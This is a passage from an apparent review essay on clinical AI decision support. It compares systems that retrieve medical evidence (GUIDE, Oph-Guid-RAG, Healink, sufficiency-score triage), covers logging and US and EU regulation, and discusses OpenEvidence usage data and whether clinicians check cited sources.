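| Oph-Guid-RAG | The answer, images of guideline pages and a record of each processing step | Nothing before the answer appears | 78 test prompts, with a model as grader |
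| Healink | A reply with a chain of evidence | The reply, at a validation stage | 400 questions with a model as grader, and 85 with physicians |
| Report editor | Draft text beside charts of the patient's data | Any sentence, the medication list and the follow-up interval | Three physicians and 24 cases |

Only GUIDE has experts judge the retrieved evidence before the system writes its recommendation, and its recommendations are for guidelines, so no individual patient is waiting. The tests in the other three cover finished text.

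### GUIDE and the use of two searches

GUIDE uses disagreement between two models to decide when to call an expert. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each write a search for the same question. The system alerts the expert if the numbers of records differ by more than 30%, or if the two sets of records overlap too little. It measures overlap with the Jaccard coefficient:

J(*A*, *B*) = records in both *A* and *B* / records in either *A* or *B*

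The alert goes off when J is below 0.5. Suppose each search returns 100 records and 60 records appear in both. Together the searches found 140 different records, so J is 60/140, or 0.43, and the expert steps in even though both searches returned the same number of records. She can then revise the search herself or describe the change she wants.

The system merges the two sets of records. Both models then read the titles and abstracts, and a study goes forward if either model marks it for inclusion. At the next stage, both models read the full articles, and an expert settles any disagreement. The expert sees each model's decision in a table and can reverse either decision.

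Lin and colleagues tested this process on 12 review questions from NICE guidelines on eye disease, with one senior specialist per question. They measured how many of the studies in the original guideline remained after each stage.

| Stage | Studies from the guideline still present (recall) | Records that belonged in the guideline (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| After the search | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| After titles and abstracts | 93.6% | 8.1% |
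| After full articles | 88.9% | 84.6% |

The alert about the search went off for 4 of the 12 questions. At the last stage, the models disagreed about 22 articles, and after the experts had ruled on them, the decisions matched the original guideline for 21. The paper describes these 22 as 16.3% of the articles screened in full, but 1,369 records had reached that stage, so the true share is about 1.6%. (The larger figure is the result of dividing by the 135 studies that the system finally included.)

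The experts therefore saw very few articles, and only one of their decisions differed from the guideline. But the process still lost about 11% of the studies it should have kept. Nearly all of these must have been studies that both models rejected, which the experts never saw.

The same weakness affected data extraction. When both models missed the same number in an article, there was no disagreement to trigger an alert. These omissions were rare in the eye-disease guidelines (2.0% of data points) but common in 20 review questions from other specialties (18.9%). Comparing two searches is a good way to detect an unreliable one, but it can't replace a list of required items, which would show a missing number as an empty cell.

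Lin and colleagues compared the full system with an automatic version that did not use the experts. Recall fell from 88.9% to 79.8% and precision from 84.6% to 66.1%. The automatic version also used one model instead of two, so the experts' absence may not account for the whole drop. The senior specialists may also have remembered the published guidelines they were helping to reproduce, which would inflate the full system's scores.

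One of the automatic version's errors shows what experts add. In a good trial, the staff who enrol patients can't know which treatment the next patient will receive. The model rated trials as safe in this respect if the report contained the word "sealed", as in sealed envelopes. Experts noticed that the reports gave no further details and treated this omission as a possible source of bias. Judging what a text leaves out is also the main task in evidence review.

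The cataract update took 192 minutes with GUIDE, including 65 minutes of the two specialists' time. A separate team without GUIDE took 23 days and spent 54 hours on screening alone. The teams included similar numbers of studies (27 and 25), and both changed advice against multifocal lenses into advice to consider them. Fifteen other cataract doctors, who did not know where each recommendation came from, gave the two new versions average scores of 3.73 and 3.87 on a five-point scale. The similar scores are encouraging, but with so few raters and a single question, they don't establish that the two methods are equally good.

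Clinicians could not spend an hour reviewing evidence for each patient, but a hospital could have specialists review the published evidence on a common question once and reuse the result until the guidelines change. The prescriber would then only need to check the patient's details and whether the evidence fits them. This arrangement would bring most of GUIDE's benefit to patient care, though Lin and colleagues did not test it.

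### Oph-Guid-RAG and answering without evidence

Oph-Guid-RAG searches 7,001 pages from 305 eye-disease guidelines and stores each page as an image. This keeps tables and flowcharts intact, whereas extracting the text can separate a dose from its column heading. It also lets the reviewer see the original page, with the surrounding exceptions and footnotes.

The system splits a complicated question into up to three smaller ones. It decides whether each needs a search, and GPT-5.2 then discards any retrieved page that seems irrelevant. If no pages remain, or if the match is weak, the system answers from what the model learned in training. The software in *Cite What You Explore* does something similar when its evidence is poor.

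The paper's example shows why this fallback is risky. The system split a treatment question about dose adjustment, drug interactions and electrolytes into three parts. It found a relevant guideline page for one part and answered the other two without evidence. It then merged the three answers into one and attached the page. A doctor who sees the page beside the answer could easily assume that it supports all three parts. The record of processing steps shows how the system answered each part, but it is a technical file that few doctors would open during a consultation.

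Answering without retrieved evidence can be reasonable, because models can often answer correctly without looking anything up, and irrelevant pages can make their answers worse. When Chen and colleagues made the eye-disease system search for every part of every question, accuracy on the hardest prompts fell from 0.66 to 0.48 out of 1. That result supports letting the system skip some searches, but it doesn't justify hiding this from the doctor. A safer design would show the two unsupported parts as empty items. The model would answer them from its training only if the doctor asked, and the screen would label every sentence of that answer. For a drug dose, giving no answer seems better still, because the doctor can look up the dose elsewhere in a minute or two.

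The tests do not show whether the page images are useful. The researchers used 78 prompts about eyes from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring rules written by doctors, and a language model applied the rules. Oph-Guid-RAG scored 0.552 overall, about the same as GPT-5.2 without retrieval (0.556) and below GPT-5.4 (0.586). On the 16 hardest prompts it scored 0.386, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 0.297 and only just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 0.376. The 30% improvement over GPT-5.2 that the paper highlights is based on only those 16 prompts. On the same prompts, Oph-Guid-RAG scored only 0.05 for completeness, half of GPT-5.2's score. The tests scored only the answers, and no doctor took part to check whether the page images made errors easier to catch.

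### Healink's evidence chain and the report editor

Healink searches a patient's earlier records, similar patients' cases and medical literature. Before it compares cases, it removes any patient with a different diagnosis or at a different stage of development, so that an adult's treatment does not end up in advice about a child. A similarly strict filter would also be useful in systems like MedPlan that use other patients' notes. Guan and colleagues say that Healink links its replies to guidelines and literature in a fully transparent chain.

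The researchers tested Healink's replies but not the chain. GPT-4-turbo scored replies to 400 real questions by how many of the points in the physician's reply each one covered. With DeepSeek as the underlying model, Healink scored 7.33 out of 10, compared with 5.87 for DeepSeek alone. In a separate test, 16 physicians rated replies to 85 questions without knowing who wrote them, and they preferred the AI's replies to those of other physicians. But the physicians who wrote the original replies were handling 40 to 60 questions per shift, so their replies were easier to beat than those of a doctor with time to think. Several of the researchers work for a healthcare company.

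Like a list of citations, an evidence chain can't show an allergy that the search missed. But the report editor, which drafts a report from a patient's medication list, device readings and conversation, marks missing data in the draft. If a patient with high blood pressure has skipped daily readings, the system marks the case as urgent, regardless of the other data. Evidence review could use the same rule and show a warning when an item is empty.

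The editor also places each chart beside the sentence it supports, on a single page where the physician can change any wording. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports, changed an estimated 8.3% of the content, and had one minor safety concern. They rated the reports 4.86 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant as good as their own, and time saved 4.79, where 5 meant no difference from writing by hand.

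Zhang and colleagues conclude that physicians can't save much time while they remain responsible for every word, because they have to check everything however accurate the draft is. This is plausible, but three physicians are too few to establish it, and the time figure is a rating, not a measurement. The drafts were also based on patient data, with no retrieved literature. If the conclusion also holds for evidence review, a better layout alone won't make the step quick. Any large time savings would have to come from reviewing fewer items, for instance by reusing evidence that a specialist has already approved.

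### Why the system must store what it retrieved

If the woman starts apixaban and has a serious bleed two months later, an investigator will want to know whether the search missed the record of her ulcer, the reviewer overlooked it, or the model didn't use it. The plan alone won't show which happened. Repeating the search may not help either, because the library, the patient's record and the software may all have changed.

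A pilot study of diabetes care shows how easily researchers can lose this information. In *CDTD-Agent*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind the report editor, built a system that combines Western medicine, traditional Chinese medicine and lifestyle advice. It searches textbooks, guidelines and 183 expert-reviewed cases, and gives the model the five best passages. Thirty senior clinicians rated its plan for one complex patient, along with plans from three general chatbots and two physicians. CDTD-Agent scored 4.47 out of 5 for how well its plan followed the evidence, the highest of the six.

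Nobody can now check the evidence behind that score, because the researchers did not keep a reliable record of the five passages, the exact instructions to the model or its settings. The passages may have been excellent, or the model may have written a good plan despite poor ones. The clinicians' ratings don't show which, because the clinicians judged whether the plan seemed to follow guidelines and did not verify its citations. In a later comparison, the same model scored lower on its own (3.37), but this removed both the search and the system's division into specialist roles, so the drop can't be attributed to the search alone.

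To their credit, Zhang and colleagues report the problem openly and recommend that future studies keep a log of every query. For evidence review, the log should contain:

- the list of required items, with the clinician's changes to it
- each query and the version of the library it searched
- the full text of every passage, in the order in which the screen displayed it
- the extracts from the patient's record, with their dates
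- the reviewer's name, decisions and reasons, and the time of each decision
- the passages that finally reached the model, and the model's version and settings
- the finished plan and any later edits.

The log needs to store the retrieved text itself because a link may lead to a revised document. It should also record which passages the reviewer could see and which she would have had to click to open. Otherwise, an investigator might blame her for missing a sentence that never appeared on her screen.

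Alu and Oluwadare's design also logs every change to the library, so an auditor can reconstruct which guidelines were available on a given day. The log is tamper-evident, meaning that later alterations leave a trace. They consider using blockchain but warn that public blockchains may be too slow for clinical use, and prefer a system with restricted access. An ordinary database that only accepts new entries would probably be enough for most hospitals.

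Even when nothing has gone wrong, the librarian can use logs to find gaps in the library, such as a kidney guideline that reviewers keep adding by hand. But logs contain sensitive patient data and need the same protection as the medical record. Doctors who expect lawyers to read their reasons may also write as little as possible, so a short menu of reasons ("out of date", "wrong patient group") would probably produce better records than an empty text box.

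### Grades beside the evidence

OpenEvidence, a company whose AI search tool serves doctors, has added a feature called EvidenceGrade that rates the evidence in its answers. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* reports that nearly two-thirds of US physicians use the tool. EvidenceGrade first checks whether a question depends on evidence, which excludes requests for definitions or summaries. It then rates each paper in the answer from A to D for quality, certainty and relevance. Rigorous systematic reviews get an A, and research on animals could get a D.

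OpenEvidence says in its press release that the grades show doctors at a glance how strong the evidence is and how safely they can apply it. A visible D could well stop a doctor from relying on a mouse study. But the grades appear with the finished answer, so they support answer review, and they describe only the papers that the tool found.

The company says it built EvidenceGrade on GRADE, which the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* calls the standard approach in guideline development. But GRADE rates all the studies of an outcome together, while EvidenceGrade gives each paper its own letter, so five papers could each earn a good grade and still contradict one another. The letter also needs to fit the patient, and a high grade for ARISTOTLE could mislead the doctor of the woman with weak kidneys. EvidenceGrade does consider relevance, but a paper that is relevant to the doctor's question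 may not be relevant to the patient if the doctor forgot to mention her kidney function.

Two web searches in October 2026 found no independent test of EvidenceGrade, although neither covered the research databases where a preprint might appear. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company's own physicians and machine-learning scientists developed it. A useful test would compare its letter grades with experts' ratings of the same papers and check whether doctors who see the grades make better decisions.

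Independence matters here because research on the company's main product has already led to a dispute. According to TechTarget, a June 2026 study in Nature Medicine found that general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence on several medical benchmarks. OpenEvidence objected that the researchers had a conflict of interest and had not dealt properly with data contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. A later preprint found that physicians preferred OpenEvidence on every measure. The news outlet STAT reported that OpenEvidence had supplied the data for that preprint, paid the participants and helped plan the data collection, without disclosing any of this. Both studies assessed answers rather than the grades.

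Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026) proposes displaying two separate scores, one for the strength of the evidence and one for the quality of the answer. In its example, an answer about salicylic acid, a skin treatment, scores 1 for evidence because no study had made the direct comparison. It scores 3 for quality because its explanation of the chemistry is correct and the missing evidence is disclosed. A single combined score would hide this difference. The scoring system is still in development, but the idea suits evidence review, where a good search that found little should lead to a different action from a bad search.

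### What the law requires of the screen

In the United States, federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the software. In guidance on this condition, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises developers to describe the software's logic and the data behind it in plain language, and to point out patient data that are missing or unexpected. A screen that groups evidence by required item and shows which items have none would fit that advice well.

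The revised guidance also no longer requires software to list alternatives to qualify for the exemption when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. The doctor must still be able to review the basis for that recommendation.

The condition requires the software to make review possible, but developers don't have to prove that doctors actually review anything. A tool could probably meet it with clear explanations and source links that hardly anyone opens. The physicians in Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study seemed to react little to invented references, so a screen can satisfy this condition and still let many errors through.

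The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about the human reviewer. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. For a care plan, this means at least that the doctor can reject the plan as easily as she can accept it. The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, which supports the case for logging, although it doesn't explicitly require the log to include every retrieved passage.

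Alu and Oluwadare expect most clinical AI to count as high-risk. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The later date is meant for AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, including many medical devices, so it probably applies to software that writes care plans.

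Neither the American condition nor Article 14 specifies when the review must happen. A developer could meet both with a well-designed check of the finished plan, so a hospital that wants its clinicians to review the evidence first will have to ask for that feature when it chooses a system.

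## Software that decides which cases need a clinician

Reviewing the evidence for every patient would take more time than a clinician has. In selective review, software estimates which cases are likely to go wrong, sends those to a clinician and accepts the rest automatically.

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* why hospitals want software that decides which cases need a clinician. (They are not the team behind the systematic-review tool.) Busy clinicians can't read the full record of every AI consultation, and if they must check each one, they may start to dismiss warnings by reflex. Privacy rules also lead hospitals to run models on their own computers, which may have only enough capacity to process each case once. That makes it hard to test an answer by repeating the consultation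 to see whether it changes.

Clinical trial recruitment offers a simple example of selective review. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes software that sorts cancer patients into eligible, not eligible and ambiguous, and emails the investigator only about the ambiguous ones. It sorted every test case correctly, whereas human reviewers sometimes settled ambiguous cases too early. But these were synthetic cases generated by language models, which are less messy than real records.

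The main argument against selective review is that no clinician looks at the cases the software accepts. *Accountability for large language models in health care* argues that the evidence is too limited to hand over clinical work on a broad scale. It cites a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real patient data.

### How the sufficiency score works

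In Qiu and colleagues' main experiments, a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, acts as the doctor. It questions a simulated patient, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. The system then estimates whether the findings were sufficient for a diagnosis and uses that estimate to decide whether a clinician should review the case.

1. The system hides the proposed diagnosis and the model's reasoning. It keeps the history, examination, laboratory results and imaging.
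2. It gives these findings to the same model with five options, from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient". The model writes nothing. The system reads the raw score that the model assigns to each option.
3. It does the same with three inputs that contain no case at all, such as an empty text, and subtracts the average of those raw scores. This corrects for any preference the model has for one option regardless of the patient.
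4. It converts the corrected scores into probabilities and takes their weighted mean.
5. The hospital runs the system on local cases with known diagnoses, ranks them by this mean, and fixes the threshold that separates the top half from the rest.
6. If the diagnoses in the top half are accurate enough, the system goes into use and accepts each new case that reaches the threshold.

In symbols, the sufficiency score is

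*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ, with *p*ᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ − *b*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ − *b*ⱼ)

where ℓᵢ is the raw score for option *i*, *b*ᵢ is the average raw score for that option when there is no case, and the weights *w*ᵢ are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose the corrected probabilities for a patient are 0%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%. Her score is 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 1 = 0.85.

Qiu and colleagues tried the simpler method of having the model state a probability, but more than 60% of the cases received either 1.0 or 0.95. So many ties made it impossible to tell which cases belonged in the top half. The weighted mean gave each of the 551 cases in their main test a different score.

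Hiding the diagnosis prevents a persuasive but wrong argument from raising the score, but it also means the score can't measure whether the diagnosis follows from the findings. For one patient with gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder, the model diagnosed biliary colic, a less serious condition. The case still scored 0.853 because the findings were sufficient, so the system accepted the wrong diagnosis. In four further runs with the same ultrasound findings, the model gave the right diagnosis.

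### The accuracy test before launch

Good results on a few dozen local cases may be luck, so Qiu and colleagues require more than a high percentage. They calculate a one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of the true accuracy among accepted cases:

lower bound = [*p* + *z*²/2*m* − *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m* + *z*²/4*m*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*m*)

*m* is the number of accepted cases, *p* is the share of them with a correct diagnosis, and *z* is 1.645. If the true accuracy were equal to the bound, a result at least this good would occur about one time in 20. The system may accept cases automatically only if the bound is at least 95%.

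Two of the study's results show how the rule works. In a set of acute-care cases, the diagnosis was correct in 273 of the 276 cases in the top half:

(0.9891 + 0.0049 − 0.0114) / 1.0098 ≈ 97.3%

This passes. In a set of patients with acute abdominal pain, 290 of 300 were correct:

(0.9667 + 0.0045 − 0.0176) / 1.0090 ≈ 94.5%

This fails, although the observed accuracy was 96.7%.

These illustrations use every case in each set, but the protocol applies the rule to a calibration subset, which in both sets had 300 cases and therefore 150 accepted ones. By the formula, a group of 150 accepted cases passes with at most three errors. A group with no errors needs at least 52 accepted cases to pass.

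If one run per patient fails the test, the hospital can try five. The model repeats the whole consultation each time, and the system accepts the cases in which the five diagnoses agree most. This suits cases whose history and test results are already on file, since a patient in a clinic can't wait for five consultations. If five runs also fail, every case goes to a clinician, which Qiu and colleagues call full deferral.

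### Where automatic acceptance passed and failed

Qiu and colleagues simulated the launch decision 200 times for each set of patients, each time choosing different calibration cases at random.

| Patients | Cases | Correct diagnoses in the top half, one run | Usual decision in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven common acute conditions | 551 | 98.91% | Accept after one run (98%) |
| Acute abdominal pain | 599 | 96.67% | Accept after five runs (82%) |
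| Many specialties | 274 | 55.47% | Full deferral (100%) |
| Liver cancer, complete records | 181 | 98.90% | Full deferral (72%) |
| Liver cancer, imaging removed | 181 | 84.62% | Full deferral (at least 98.5%) |
| Liver cancer, enriched with a rarer type | 514 | 88.33% | Full deferral (at least 98.5%) |

For the acute conditions, the score sent 85 of the 88 wrong diagnoses (96.59%) to review. About 31% of the cases in the review group were wrong, compared with 16% of all cases, so a clinician would see roughly twice as many wrong diagnoses per case reviewed. Accepting the half of cases with the best agreement across five runs gave the same accuracy, but the score needed about 80% less computing, mostly because it ran one consultation instead of five.

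These were favourable conditions, with seven possible diseases and simulated patients. The researchers also left out 23 cases of pancreatic cancer because the diagnosis depended heavily on scans. They registered the study only after completing the main analyses. One of the two first authors works for Mindray, a medical device maker, which did not fund the study.

The many-specialties set was too difficult for the model. A larger model raised accuracy in the top half to 81%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cloud model, raised it to 86%. Neither passed, even when the researchers lowered the requirement to 90%. In one case of tuberculosis of the nervous system, three of the five runs found a positive tuberculosis test but still gave a different diagnosis.

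The liver results depended heavily on work radiologists had already done. When the researchers hid the radiologists' conclusions but left their descriptions of the scans, accuracy in the top half fell from 98.90% to 94.51%. With complete records, the model was no more accurate overall than a simple search for cancer terms in the imaging reports. Full deferral was still the usual decision because only 60 calibration cases reached the top half, and one error among them is enough to fail.

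Accuracy also fell as the rarer cancer's share of cases rose, even with complete records. That cancer makes up about 10–15% of primary liver cancers. When its share was 20% or more, accuracy in the top half approached or fell below 95%. A hospital that receives many unusual referrals therefore can't rely on a passing test result from another hospital.

A system can pass and still make many errors. If a hospital accepts 1,000 cases automatically and 95% are correct, 50 patients have a wrong diagnosis that no clinician has checked. When Qiu and colleagues raised the requirement to 98%, more than 85% of simulations ended in full deferral, even for the two acute sets. A hospital would need far more than 300 local cases to show that a system meets a stricter standard.

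### From diagnoses to care plans

Qiu and colleagues' score measures whether a patient's findings are sufficient for a diagnosis. It does not assess retrieved literature or whether a care plan is justified. For example, the diagnosis of the 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation is certain, so she would probably score close to 1 and go straight into the accepted group. But her plan would still lack a recent bleeding history, and the two drug labels would still conflict on her dose.

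A version for care plans could score each required item separately, using the passages retrieved for that item. Testing it would be harder than testing diagnoses. Pathology reports showed which liver cancer each patient had, but there is often more than one good care plan, so experts would have to agree on which plans are acceptable. For the software to accept half of all cases, a hospital would need to test it on at least 104 cases reviewed this way, and with 104 it would pass only if the accepted half contained no errors.

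Low certainty of evidence alone is also a poor reason to defer. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* makes this point about Quicker, a system that helps write guidelines, and recommends that Quicker report the GRADE certainty of the evidence separately from the model's confidence that it has read the evidence correctly. Only low confidence should trigger deferral, and someone should first test whether the confidence figures are reliable. The trial evidence for the woman with weak kidneys will be indirect whoever reads it, so sending her case to another clinician for that reason alone would cause delay without improving the evidence.

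Because the model misdiagnoses so many of the deferred cases, Qiu and colleagues recommend that the reviewer's screen hide the model's diagnosis and reasoning by default and show only the findings and a warning of low reliability. This comes close to evidence review, since the clinician would form her own view before seeing the model's. But no clinician tried such a screen in the study, and the cost figures leave out clinicians' time.

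### Blocking an answer until there is enough evidence

A system can also hold back the model's answer until enough evidence has arrived. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this could help. They divided 1,050 published case reports into single findings, about 26 per case, and revealed them one at a time. After each finding, a model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses. The researchers kept only cases in which three other language models agreed on the earliest point at which the findings left only one possible diagnosis.

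Models often answered before that point. Qwen3-8B did so in 99.1% of cases and Kimi-K2.5 in 15.8%. Early answers were more common when models reasoned at length before each decision, and all seven models tested in this mode answered early in at least 94% of cases.

In an experiment called Natural Gate, the researchers reran the cases that a model had answered too early, and the system blocked every diagnosis until the marked point. The model could then answer or keep waiting. Qwen3-32B had 371 such cases. The gate changed 32.9% of them from wrong to right and 3.2% from right to wrong, raising accuracy on them from 32.6% to 62.3%. For the other eight models, it changed between 37.1% and 50.5% of the cases from wrong to right and between 1.9% and 6.2% from right to wrong.

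No hospital could use this gate, because the three models that marked the right moment were given the whole case, including test results that a working system would not yet have. The experiment estimates how much perfect timing would help, and part of the gain comes from having more findings.

The abstention system from the same paper checks each proposed diagnosis against the patient's record and works without the marked points. With Qwen3-32B, it reduced early answers from 36.0% to 14.4% of cases and raised accuracy from 50.9% to 62.9%.

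These models' poor timing seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' good results from a small model of the same family. The cases probably explain much of the difference, since Feng and colleagues used 953 diagnoses, many of them rare. The tasks also differ. A model that ranks cases only has to score the better-documented ones higher, and the hospital then chooses the threshold. A model that decides when to answer also has to get the threshold right.

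### Automatic graders of retrieved passages

Some software grades each retrieved item before the model writes its answer, at the same point where a clinician would carry out evidence review. Leema, Rajashri and colleagues (2026), in *MMCRAG-Resp*, built such a grader for lung disease. Their system retrieves records of other patients as well as guideline passages, and scores the retrieved items by a fixed formula:

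relevance score = 0.45 × spirometry match + 0.30 × symptom overlap + 0.25 × embedding similarity

The match on spirometry, a breathing test, is 1 if the retrieved record shows the same breathing pattern as the patient, 0.5 if there are no spirometry data and 0 if the patterns contradict each other. The system accepts an item that scores at least 0.72, after removing any statements that contradict the case. For scores from 0.40 up to 0.72, it adds related records and a guideline passage. Below 0.40, it rejects the result and searches again, using a model's description of what a suitable document would contain.

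The researchers chose the weights by clinical judgment and trial and error, and some results are odd. For example, a record with the same symptoms as the patient and a perfect similarity score, but a contradictory breathing pattern, scores 0.55. This puts it in the middle group, so it could still reach the model. If a contradiction is serious enough to make a record unsafe, a separate rule should exclude it, as in the digital-twin proposal, where failing one mandatory check is decisive.

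On 200 test questions, the share of relevant records among the first ten rose from 51% with ordinary retrieval to 81%, and the share of generated sentences unsupported by the retrieved evidence fell from 38% to 11%. However, the expert judged relevance by matching diagnoses and breathing patterns, and breathing pattern has the largest weight in the formula. Some of the improvement in retrieval therefore comes from how the test was designed. None of the three paths sends the case to a clinician.

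Other graders use a language model to judge relevance, and the model can give much higher scores than a specialist would. *MedTutor* (2026) describes a system that finds papers to accompany radiology teaching cases. On a sample of 50 cases, three radiologists rated the papers' relevance 2.88 out of 5 on average, while language models rated it 4.20. A hospital that accepted every paper the models scored above 3 would probably accept many that radiologists consider poor matches.

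Graders can also be too strict, as GPT-4o was when Kim and colleagues tested it as a filter. A model's labels can also vary when researchers repeat the same prompt, according to studies cited in *MedPAIR* (2025). Before using a grader, a hospital should therefore have clinicians label a sample of its own passages and check which kind of error the grader makes more often.

A related method uses a second model to check whether a quotation supports the conclusion drawn from it. *Show Your Work* applied this to the eligibility rules of clinical trials. Discarding weakly supported conclusions made the remaining ones more accurate but left more for people to do by hand. That trade-off is reasonable only if clinicians have time to review the discarded cases, so that they don't sit in a queue.

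A passage on the right topic may still not apply to the patient. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of an answer that recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to a patient whose LDL cholesterol is 195 mg/dL. The answer cites US guidance that excludes people above 190. A statin may be right for this patient, but the cited guidance doesn't justify it. A grader that checked only the topic would rate the passage highly.

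LingSante MedGuard checks finished answers, so it supports answer review. It labels an answer "unsafe" both when it finds a violation and when missing or conflicting information leaves a serious safety concern unresolved. This is cautious, but a clinician has to read the reason given with the label to know whether to correct the answer or look for more evidence.

However well it judges relevance, a grader can't flag a passage that the search missed, so a list of required items is still necessary.

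### When the screen has the same blind spots

The most serious objection to automatic screening is that the screening model may have the same gaps in medical information as the first model. Suppose neither model accounts for the effect of kidney function on a drug's dose. The system then won't search for the dosing rule, and the screen won't flag that it is missing.

Qiu and colleagues' main experiments are open to this objection because one small model played both the doctor and the simulated patient, scored the evidence and judged whether the diagnosis was correct. The judging seems sound for the acute conditions, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agreed with 99.46% of the verdicts. Agreement was lower, at 86–90%, on the set covering many specialties.

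Repeating a consultation helps with random errors but not with consistent ones. When the researchers hid the radiologists' conclusions or removed the imaging, some patients repeatedly received the same wrong diagnosis with high sufficiency scores. A hospital that took agreement between runs as proof of a correct diagnosis would be most confident in these errors.

There is only weak evidence that using a different model for the screen helps. Qiu and colleagues replaced the scoring model with a larger one from the same family and with Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, but neither ranked the cases clearly better than the original. Sharing a model may have done little harm, or all three models may have had the same blind spots. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

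Panels of models may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Williams and colleagues that compared five language models with clinicians as judges of medical answers. The best model reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and combining the models' verdicts improved agreement only a little, as would be expected if the models tend to make the same mistakes. The study concerned finished answers, however, rather than retrieved evidence.

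Giving a model new information seems to improve its diagnoses more than having it check them. Feng and colleagues' abstention system uses the same model to make and check each diagnosis, and it also has a reference library on how to tell similar diseases apart. In tests on 200 cases with five models, removing the check lowered accuracy by 3.5–9.0 percentage points, and removing the library lowered it by 9.0–14.5. The library may have helped more because it supplied facts that the model might not have known or used.

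For care plans, a list of required items written by specialists could serve the same purpose. A fixed rule can check whether the record contains a creatinine result from the past month and send the case to a clinician if it doesn't. The rule doesn't use a language model, so model errors can't affect it. It will miss anything the specialists forgot to list, which is a good reason to combine it with a score.

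A score can also catch some gaps in an individual record. In the enriched liver set, 11 patients had no imaging reports from the 90 days before their procedure, and none were in the accepted half. That is encouraging, but 11 patients is a small sample, and a missing scan is an obvious gap that would be easier to detect than a missing sentence about a bleeding ulcer.

Qiu and colleagues advise hospitals to keep measuring errors among accepted cases after launch, since the mix of patients can change. Clinicians therefore have to check some of the cases the software accepted, and the sample can't be small. For acute conditions, the researchers found that about one accepted case in 92 was wrong. At that rate, a random sample of 50 would contain no errors more than half the time.

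## What is known from everyday clinical use

A hospital that samples accepted cases after launch learns how often its own system goes wrong. A JAMA study published on 15 October 2026 covers far more activity, but it examines who uses such a tool and for what. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that researchers from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed 271 million queries that 952,008 US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026.

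Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the de-identified data but did not fund the study. The company says that roughly 650,000 US doctors actively use the tool, according to beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, which reposts an NBC News report. The study counted 556,200 physicians over its whole two and a half years, though the two counts may define a user differently.

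### Who asks, and about what

Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over the period. The average active user went from sending 18 queries a month to 39.5, which is about two per working day. Clinicians with fewer than ten years in practice averaged 43.4 queries a month, compared with 29.9 for those with at least 20 years. Physicians within a decade of finishing medical school sent 61.8% of physician queries.

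Arab 48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026), an Arabic news report on the study, adds that the researchers sorted a sample of 38.8 million queries by topic. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' questions and diagnosis 13.9%. The treatment questions included which drug to choose, how to adjust its dose and whether it was safe. These decisions go into a care plan, whereas most of the experiments on missed errors tested diagnosis.

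Physicians also asked a great deal about other people's fields:

| Specialty | Share of queries outside the specialty |
|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 88% |
| Anaesthesiology | 73% |
| Surgery | About 70% |
| Oncology and haematology | 35% |

A doctor reviewing evidence outside her specialty is less able to see what is missing. A cardiologist who looks up apixaban will probably consider kidney function without a prompt, but a surgeon might not. TechTarget notes that doctors mostly looked for literature and guidelines on questions within their specialty, and for information about a disease or drug on questions outside it. Doctors outside their specialty seem to want a fact they can use rather than studies to weigh, and they may be the least inclined to open the source.

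The figures probably overstate how unfamiliar the topics were. An emergency physician treats heart attacks, overdoses and broken hips in one shift, so a question about atrial fibrillation could count as outside her specialty even though she sees the condition every week. The 70% for surgeons is harder to explain this way.

### Whether clinicians open the sources

Neither TechTarget nor Arab 48 reports how often users opened a cited paper. OpenEvidence could probably count this, since the links are in its own answers, and the count would be more useful than any of the totals above for judging how well users review the evidence.

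Doctors' statements to journalists are weak evidence of how often they check references. Mint, summarising the same NBC report, quotes Kassel Galaty, an emergency physician: "I usually click through to the referenced papers." Some other doctors told NBC that they routinely verify the cited studies before acting. But NBC spoke with only a little over two dozen people, some of them administrators, students or researchers. "Usually" could mean 60% of the time or 95%, and people tend to overstate habits that their profession expects of them. The physicians in Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study were no less satisfied with reports whose references were mostly invented, which would be surprising if they had been opening the references.

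If clinicians do skip the sources, lack of time can't fully explain why. The average user makes two queries per working day and could open one paper per answer without much trouble, though a heavy user could not.

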